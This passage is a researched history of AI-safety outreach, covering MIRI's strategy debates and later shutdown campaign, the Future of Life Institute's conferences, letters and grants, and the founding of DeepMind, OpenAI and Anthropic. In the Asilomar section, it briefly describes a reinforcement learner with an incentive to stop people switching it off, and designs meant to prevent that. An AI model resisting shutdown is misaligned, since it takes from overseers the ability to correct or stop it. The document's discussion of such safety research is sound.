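On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers to argue about the new strategy. The researchers were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 article and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other they could not believe what MIRI was doing. According to the transcript released by MIRI (2014), he wanted to know whether the research would help directly and whether MIRI was "targeting the right group of people".

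Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to some AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. He thought an AGI project's programmers would have to design for safety from the beginning, with far more concern for it than any existing project showed. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do the research themselves, and did not expect them to influence others. Muehlhauser added that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did. He hoped some of the mathematicians would then think about strategy too, and was inviting workshop participants to read a draft of Bostrom's book.

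Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also described a trade-off between technical research and outreach. If researchers do a great deal of technical work on safety, AI developers may be able to add the results late in the design of a system. Building in safety from the start requires less technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade developers to do it. On this view, MIRI had chosen an approach that depended on persuasion just as it was giving up most of its outreach. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently careful team, in MIRI or elsewhere, might do the work itself, but that required the team to finish before the others.

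They also disagreed about how dangerous ordinary methods were. Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust, and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky was content to use statistical learning for parts of a system, such as vision. But he worried that a system might pass 10,000 trials in simulation and then fail in the real world, because the real world differs from the simulated trials and an AI that can rewrite itself may face conditions that nobody could test beforehand. He returned to his old example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces, but Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible.

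According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed sharply with Yudkowsky about academics. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose problems by their importance, and that many would do good work on Friendly AI if someone could get them to work on it. Yudkowsky thought many different things were going wrong in academia. Steinhardt and Amodei said a plain-English description of a problem would be enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky replied that such people were a miracle he did not intend to rely on, and that MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before passing it on. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

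Steinhardt drafted the summary, and Yudkowsky rewrote his own side of it because he thought the draft misrepresented him, so it should represent both positions fairly. Later events supported the critics on the narrower question of how to approach academics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt wrote with others in 2016, described its problems largely in plain language for machine learning researchers, many of whom went on to work on them. This does not settle whether that research can make a superintelligence safe, which was Yudkowsky's greater concern.

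Steinhardt developed the point in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) summarised. He thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle to reaching other researchers than the inferential distance MIRI's staff had blamed. He would have started from two points engineers already accept, that badly designed systems cause harm and that people rely more and more on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar paper, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited about that framing. Engineers would have accepted it more easily, but it could also have left them thinking about ordinary software errors rather than extinction.

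### Back to the public

MIRI changed course again in 2023. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) listed its objectives as policy, communications and research, and MIRI expected the first two to matter more than the third. The policy objective was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. The communications work was mainly meant to support this objective. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the aim more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. At the end of 2024, MIRI had reserves for about two years, according to a summary posted under *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

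MIRI's earlier outreach had mainly sought people and money for research. MIRI now doubted that this research could succeed in time, and it wanted voters and governments to stop the technology, which required a far larger audience. The prestige of Oxford and Cambridge was no longer a reason to leave outreach to them, since neither university was campaigning for a shutdown.

Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that a ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy equipment while AI research needs only "a few computers". That objection is weaker now because training the leading models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find. It would become stronger again if researchers learned to build equally capable systems with much less hardware.

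The campaign centred on a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, describe one way this might happen and call for an immediate halt. MIRI (2025) said they hoped to rally enough "key decision-makers and regular people" to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky had spent years trying to reach a small number of unusually good reasoners, and was now writing for the general public.

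The book came out on 16 September 2025 and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction combined, and eighth for hardcovers, according to the Less Wrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The rankings show that it sold well compared with other books at the time, but not how many copies were sold. One reader of the post was puzzled that the book had so few reviews on Amazon. Another thought that bookshops give weight to the list when deciding what to stock. If so, the ranking may have brought in readers.

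*The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among their best books of 2025, according to Tattered Cover's bookshop listing (2025). These choices are better evidence of the book's reception than the praise on the publishers' pages, since publishers do not print unfavourable reviews. Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, but he had been warning about AI since at least 2014. The lists show only that editors found the book worth reading, and they may not have accepted its conclusion.

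MIRI has kept up the campaign since. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) again argued for an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. It has started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book. Unlike the Harry Potter paperbacks that MIRI gave away in 2013, the book argues directly about AI. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI. The memo responds to the obvious objection that China would carry on alone if others halted, though discussing rules is a much smaller step than stopping.

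Karnofsky's complaint that the activities did not fit the goals no longer applies, because a public campaign is a natural way to seek a political agreement. His complaint about feedback is harder to dismiss. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a staff member wrote that MIRI wanted the freedom to try various unusual things, each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". That is a reasonable way to look for a rare success. But in 2012 Karnofsky had asked the Institute to define success so that donors could tell later whether it had failed, which does not require proof in advance.

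## The Future of Life Institute's conferences, open letter and grants, 2014–2017

Amodei and Steinhardt told MIRI in 2013 that academics would work on AI safety if someone described the problems to them in plain English. In 2014, Tegmark, Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston. It tried something similar on a larger scale, inviting leading AI researchers to a conference, asking them to sign a letter that few of them could object to, and then offering grants for the kind of research the letter recommended.

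### A volunteer institute and a newspaper article

The institute opened with an event at MIT on 24 May 2014 about the benefits and risks of future technology. The institute relied on volunteers, and its president, Tegmark, was a physicist with no standing as an AI researcher. But he knew famous scientists. Three weeks before the event, The Independent had published *Stephen Hawking*, an article Tegmark wrote with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek.

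The four scientists began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine, and warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They discussed autonomous weapons and then economic upheaval before turning to machines that redesign themselves. They wrote that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it, and its long-term effect on whether it can be controlled at all. They thought humanity was doing too little to prepare, as if a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades and we had replied that we would leave the lights on.

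They also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes: MIRI, the Oxford and Cambridge centres, and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute had yet to hold its opening event, and their biographical note did not mention that Tegmark had helped to found it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn and the Cambridge centre helped fund and organise it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a committee of 11 planned the scientific side. It included Russell and Norvig, all three founders of DeepMind (which Google had bought a year earlier), and Horvitz and Selman, who had reported on the panel that was very sceptical about an intelligence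 explosion. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or the Oxford institute. Invited AI researchers could see that respected colleagues were behind the conference, which had rarely been true of the Singularity Summit.

About 80 people attended the conference, according to the institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. The caption to the group photograph names 79, of whom at least 12, or about 15%, belonged to the existing safety groups at MIRI, Oxford and Cambridge, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser. At least seven were from Google or DeepMind, among them Google's general counsel. Many of the others were academics in computer science, economics, law or philosophy. The main gap was in deep learning. Ilya Sutskever of Google, who helped to found OpenAI later that year, attended, but the photograph does not include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, the field's best-known pioneers.

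The organisers kept journalists out and agreed not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They did not announce the conference until it was over, according to the Less Wrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. This was an obvious precaution after the coverage of the Cambridge centre, because it let professors speculate about machines escaping human control without sensational press reports the next day. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell how much the participants disagreed.

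The programme introduced the danger gradually. The first morning had one overview talk each on law, economics, how to create human-level AI, and the long-term future, the last by Russell. A three-hour session on jobs and the economy followed later that day. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, under instructions to leave the machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Yudkowsky and Legg. The final session, on Monday, covered law and ethics. One of its questions was what would happen to carmakers if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, since they could expect 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and no thanks for the lives saved.

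MIRI's central concern was thus the subject of one of the four long sessions, compared with about one in thirteen items at the Summits. People also had time to argue about it, because the schedule left more than two hours free on each of the two full days for small groups on the beach.

### A letter that sceptics could sign

According to the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, almost everyone at the conference had signed an open letter by the end. The institute published the letter on 11 January as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre, the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers.

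The four-paragraph letter begins by describing recent progress in tasks such as speech recognition and explaining that, once a technology makes money, even small improvements attract more investment. The signatories then recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that the systems must do what people want. They conclude that such research is important, timely and possible now. An attached document gives examples from economics, law, computer security and AI itself.

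The signatories mentioned "potential pitfalls", but the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter. In its most memorable passage, taken almost word for word from the *Independent* article, the signatories said that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve when AI magnifies it. In the newspaper, the four scientists followed this passage with a warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the signatories followed it with a call for research.

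The letter's milder wording made agreement much easier. Someone who worried about crashes in self-driving cars and someone who worried about human extinction could both want machines that do what people intend. Signing did not commit anyone to stopping anything, and signatories could hope for more money for their field. This approach resembled Steinhardt's earlier advice to start from what engineers already accept, and he attended the conference and signed the letter.

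The letter's signatories included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, research leaders at Microsoft and IBM, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the association reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, and the count on the institute's website is now 11,251. Etzioni also signed, and a year later he was publicly disputing that superintelligence was a threat. This was consistent with signing, because the letter didn't commit him to a view on superintelligence. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that researchers had come to fear extinction, but much better evidence that a senior researcher could now support work on AI safety in public.

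Many reporters missed the letter's caution. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* reversed the request, since the signatories wanted more research and had not promised to restrain any. Statt's (2015) CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began with a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was more sober. It listed weapons that kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars and the possible loss of control over AI among the subjects for study. None of these is in the letter itself, so AFP's reporter had presumably looked at the attached document.

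Tegmark complained in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. He blamed the commercial value of fear. That was probably part of the reason, but the institute had also recruited Hawking and Musk, whose fame brought the letter attention. Both had recently made alarming statements about AI, and reporters were bound to read the letter in that light, which made its careful wording easier to overlook.

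In March 2023 the institute used an open letter to call on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, warning of "an out-of-control race", as quoted in Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. This letter was meant to put public pressure on companies, whereas the 2015 letter had sought the widest possible agreement among researchers.

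### Musk's $10 million

Days after the first letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. In the announcement, Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were calling safety important. The institute later wrote that seeing researchers agree on this had moved him to give. He was almost certainly alarmed before the letter, because he had compared AI unfavourably with nuclear weapons the year before and had spoken at the conference. But he also needed researchers to fund, and the conference and letter showed that respected ones would accept the money. The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), gave readers a rather different idea of the gift's purpose.

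The response was large for such an unusual subject. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams had asked for a total of about $100 million by the end of March. Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals by 17 May, and a panel chose the winners in late June. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. About one applicant in eight received a grant. The institute's later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

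The largest award, about $1.5 million, went to the Oxford and Cambridge centres already working on existential risk. It was more than a fifth of the total and funded a joint research centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford, in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), expected this to make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Most awards were far smaller. A study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000, according to *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news story on the Oxford Martin School's website. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this and a smaller Oxford grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

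The projects covered a wide range of problems. Three teams worked on AI that learns people's preferences by watching their behaviour. Dietterich, the president of the American association, studied how a learning system can recognise situations its designers did not anticipate. Another team worked on software that writes programs from a short description. If someone asks such software for a word beginning with "a", it may return just "a", which meets the request but is useless. This is a harmless version of the problem in Yudkowsky's essays about wishes, and a computer scientist could study it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

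Some of the funded teams disagreed about how to make a self-improving AI safe. MIRI looked for mathematical foundations, including a model of an agent that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, argued that proofs about such systems rest on unrealistic assumptions and prove very little about the real world. It proposed that an AI should make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported. It was sensible to fund both approaches because nobody in 2015 knew which would work.

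### Open Philanthropy's contribution and review

Musk's gift provided $6 million for this round. Open Philanthropy thought this would leave good proposals without funding, so it added $1,186,000. Musk had also required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years, which made it awkward to fund projects that lasted only one or two years. The extra money made these projects easier to fund, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped about ten teams rearrange their budgets. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

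Open Philanthropy was pleased with the conference, the applicants and the panel's decisions, but it had some complaints. The institute had given it too favourable an impression of how many first-round proposals were very strong. Reviewers advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants wondered whether so small a grant was worth the paperwork. Several strong teams withdrew between rounds. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, a serious gap in hindsight, and Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might be part of the reason.

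Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reviewed the programme after a year and a half. By then, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure output, and the workshop count could include events that a grantee only attended. The review also considered which projects would have gone ahead without the programme.

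| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to help the field grow | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Perhaps worth funding directly, and unlikely to have happened otherwise |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some might have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
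| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups account for 29 of the 37 grants, if none of them overlap. On that count, about a third of the projects looked clearly promising, and at least a dozen of the others may have needed the money less. These judgements were tentative, because Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth. The review was fairly restrained, although Open Philanthropy had several reasons to be generous. It had paid for the programme, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Dewey, one of the two staff members whose impressions it reported, had also helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy.

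It was unclear which of the 37 projects had depended on Open Philanthropy's money. About eight had been below the cut-off before it decided to contribute, but the panel might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well after a year. The programme would have gone ahead with Musk's money alone.

Their main new worry was that some researchers might relabel their existing work as safety research. Any new source of money creates this temptation, and the broad phrase "robust and beneficial" made relabelling easier. Paper counts cannot detect the problem, because relabelled projects produce papers too. The review also did not count how many grantees stayed in the field, which would have been a better measure of lasting change.

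The best sign of wider influence came from the US National Science Foundation, where a programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for similar language in a call for research proposals, and the agency, which had far more money than the institute, thus asked the field for work of this kind. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. It credited the grants with supporting a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. It also believed that press articles on AI risk had recently become more accurate, but did not know whether the grants had contributed.

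### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. The grantees first met for two days to discuss their projects, and a larger group then joined them for two and a half days. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) called it partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had also been working on it in secret.

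The blogger thought the organisers had made it easy for cautious people to attend. They scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence among days of talks on weapons, biased algorithms and unemployment, so that a sceptic could claim to have come for the other talks. Prestigious researchers, including some who publicly doubted that superintelligence was a concern, then saw their peers applauded for calling for an end to the taboo. The blogger believed this gave a general impression that researchers agreed, whether or not they did. Even a false impression could be useful, because the postdoctoral researcher and the professor had each kept quiet out of a mistaken belief about what other people thought.

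The conference also produced 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how. The organisers collected opinions from published reports on AI, reduced them to a list and sent it to the participants for comment before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a revised list and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept those that at least 90% supported. A Harvard philosopher led a calm discussion at the blogger's table, while people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The blogger still thought most of the resulting principles were platitudes.

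This was a likely result of the 90% rule, which excluded anything that more than a tenth of a mixed group disliked. But the final list, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), was bolder than the 2015 letter. Its last five items concern the longer term. One requires planning and mitigation for catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", and another requires strict controls on AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself. The institute had avoided such language altogether two years earlier. Doubters could still sign, because someone who thought the chance of extinction negligible could take "expected impact" to mean that very little planning was necessary.

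The institute soon had signatures from 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people. But *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (Garbowski, 2017) described the signatories as leading figures in transhumanism and representatives of technology companies, so the old association with transhumanism persisted.

The principles had little direct effect on law. California's Assembly endorsed them on 25 June 2018 and its Senate on 30 August, according to the California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018). The resolution only expressed support, so legislators had little reason to oppose it, and none voted against it. When legislators proposed a nearly identical resolution five years later, a committee analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), noted that the principles were not legally binding but suggested that legislators could use them when deciding on matters such as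 facial recognition. The Assembly passed the second resolution by 74 votes to none and sent it to the Senate, according to the California State Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023).

Company policies are also hard to trace to the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) listed research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the endorsers, but a researcher's signature does not bind an employer. Under the fifth principle, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. It does not define cutting corners or name anyone to check. The AI researchers banned nothing at Asilomar, whereas biologists who met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA ended up banning several kinds of experiment, as one of the blog's readers recalled.

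The blogger noticed another limit, which was that nearly everyone at the conference was American or European. Discussion of an arms race focused on how two rival teams, each close to superintelligence, might both skip safety testing in order to finish first. International cooperation was the obvious remedy, but the participants had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, and the blogger asked readers for some.

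### Premature, or a distraction?

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Some critics doubted that machines could become dangerous in the way he described. The computing professor Mark Bishop replied in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons* that computers fundamentally lack understanding and consciousness. Consciousness matters little, since a machine could pursue a harmful goal without it. A lack of understanding would matter more if it kept machines from doing difficult things, but it has limited them much less than many people expected at the time.

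Tegmark answered critics who thought the danger too distant to deserve attention by saying that most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico gave better than even odds that machines would match humans at all cognitive tasks within their lifetimes. These researchers had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, so this shows only that some serious researchers held the view. A stronger reply came out of the technical discussions at Asilomar. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise its reward, which gives it an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off. Researchers there discussed a system that would instead treat rewards as evidence about what people want, and allow for the possibility that it had misread that evidence. If a person reached for the off switch, the system could infer that they had a good reason and let them use it. The researchers thought the idea feasible,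 but it would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. If safety requires changes that deep, it is better to start looking for them early.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed both the letter and the principles, yet he called the worry about superhuman AI a distraction. He agreed with the principle that nobody should make strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but he was much more concerned about people losing their jobs, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill, than about a machine deciding to do so on its own. Yampolskiy took the opposite view of the same principle. He argued that cryptography researchers assume the worst case, and that people who prepare for extremely capable AI will still be in good shape if they turn out to be wrong.

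Yampolskiy's comparison is useful for deciding what a safe design must withstand, but it is less convincing about priorities, which were Weld's concern, because time spent preparing for one danger is not available for another. The institute's best answer to Weld was that its grants also paid for work on jobs, weapons and the law. His complaint applies better to the press coverage, and Tegmark agreed with him on this. When the institute announced the grants, in the week a new *Terminator* film opened, Tegmark said the trouble with the Terminator story was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

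## Links between the outreach and the founding of AI companies

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, and in December he helped start OpenAI, which now builds some of the most capable AI systems. Similar links connect the Singularity Institute with DeepMind, and effective altruism with Anthropic. Critics conclude that the people who warned about AI helped bring about what they feared. There is good evidence for most of the links, but it is much harder to show that AI would have developed more slowly without them.

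### How DeepMind found its first investor

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Legg was the one who knew the Singularity Institute. He had argued with Yudkowsky online in 2008, and according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, the Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize for his doctorate. The evidence for the prize is weak, because an older version of the article attributes it to a "Canadian" Singularity Institute and traces the story to the introduction of an interview on a self-published blog.

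Legg's ambition came at least partly from elsewhere. According to EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023), Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* influenced his early forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which led him to return to university for a doctorate. There is therefore at least as good a case that Kurzweil drew Legg into the field as that Yudkowsky did. According to a profile in TIME, Legg came up with the term "AGI" in 2002, unaware that a physicist had already used it, and popularised it with Goertzel, his former boss.

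The fullest account of what happened next comes from Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (*Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*), he said a talk by Legg in 2009 caused the company's founding. Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that it might do things people could not control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question, almost giggling. Mallaby thought people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is absurd. Legg evidently accepted the warning but still wanted to build superintelligence.

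At the 2010 Singularity Summit, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's history. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at a book launch (Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*). In this version, Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, which Thiel played well. Thiel invited him home the next day, and Hassabis made his real pitch there. The two versions are compatible, but both depend on Mallaby's research.

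Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby said Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in AI so long before there would be a product. Mallaby also told Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and that the investment was approved because of Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had championed Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The investment therefore depended both on the meeting at the Singularity Summit and on Nosek, who was looking for the next Musk.

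Hassabis would probably have worked on AI in any case, and Mallaby thinks so too. He had wanted to build it since he was about 17, and a book by Hofstadter, who later spoke at the first Summit as a sceptic, had convinced him that it was possible. But he could not do it at a university, and investors in 2010 thought the idea was crazy, so without Thiel the company might have started later or not at all. The introduction took the Institute very little effort, and it is the clearest case of the Institute's outreach helping an AI company.

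Tallinn has said that his fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company, although writers often name him and Thiel together as its first backers. According to the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), he told a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that he had no doubt people would create an AI superior to humans in the near future, and that it would wipe them out. Someone who holds both beliefs may want a stake in the leading company to know what it is doing and perhaps to influence it, though a 1% stake gives very little control.

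Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, about six months after the Summit, and the notes do not mention DeepMind. The staff were guarding against leaks of technical knowledge, but the Institute's most useful contribution to AGI had probably been its contacts.

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had backed both of them. Musk said his own project was the most important in the world, because people could move to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build a rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. Mallaby, who told this story at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the conversation took place before Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014. Musk therefore seems to have taken an interest in AI before *Superintelligence* came out, although the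 book may have strengthened his fears.

Musk invested in DeepMind, and his boasting about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, according to a Less Wrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Hassabis turned down Musk's own offer, mainly because Google could provide enough computing power. Musk also quarrelled with Page at a party, where Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. From then on, Musk had reason to want a competitor to Google, because he feared what Page might do with AI and resented losing DeepMind.

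DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX in 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were supporting a competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis was angry because he believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him. He had hoped to bring the best researchers together in one careful project, so that no rivals would be rushing to finish first.

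Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, left stronger written evidence of his reasons. In a February 2015 essay, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is strong evidence that the warning contributed to the company's founding, because Altman wrote it privately and before OpenAI was founded. But Musk was rich and feared Google, so Altman also had a strong incentive to present the project to him in those terms.

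In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *The end is nigh*, Sam Alton's article in *The Spectator*, quotes the remark. In the same post Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and that he had got "many of us" interested in it and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was in a position to know why he had started OpenAI, though he was writing seven years later about a man who had become one of its fiercest critics. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". If Altman is right, Yudkowsky persuaded the founders to take AGI seriously, but they then drew a conclusion he rejected.

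Altman recalled that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it, according to Fortune (2025). A community that had discussed AGI for years was therefore useful to someone starting a company. But OpenAI's most important recruit, Sutskever, had made his name by helping to create AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in pictures far better than earlier ones. Altman said that he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference. Google and DeepMind valued Sutskever for his work on deep learning and tried hard to keep him.

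### Anthropic's founders and backers

Anthropic's links are more personal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, debated strategy with MIRI in 2013 and later became a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, then at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first.

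These contacts show that Anthropic's founders knew the arguments about existential risk well and knew the people who funded work on it, but not that MIRI persuaded them. In the 2013 debate, Amodei had disagreed with Yudkowsky on several points.

Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn has pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested later, when FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, which was already well established. Accounts of the company often list Bankman-Fried alongside the first-round investors.

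Tallinn has also defended his own investment in Anthropic. He argued that Amodei and his colleagues could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want ordinary venture capitalists to have much influence on their early strategy. He conceded that investors known for their concern about safety may have helped the company recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to Less Wrong, had turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and partly because a stake might bias him in the company's favour.

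Tallinn is probably right about the money, since well-known AI researchers could raise large sums by 2021. His concession about recruitment is more important, because people who feared AI needed a reason to work for a company that was building it. Staff have continued to move. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left later that year to help Anthropic design the character of its AI system, Claude.

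### The case that the warnings sped AI up

The Critic argued in July 2026 that computer superintelligence was a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Page and the rationality community made it mainstream. Thiel's $2 million for DeepMind supports this, because it arrived when the company had few alternatives. But by late 2012 he considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and Founders Fund backed out of leading its third round. People connected with the outreach had paid for the first stage, but Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million and paid for nearly everything afterwards, spending almost $1 billion a year on its research.

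The warnings may also have made AI more attractive to ambitious people, because building a technology that could end the world would be historic. Altman told Mallaby, unprompted, that he shared a birthday with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Hassabis was delighted that DeepMind's first office stood near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody can measure this effect, but Yudkowsky himself had once reacted to the idea of superintelligence by deciding to spend his life creating it.

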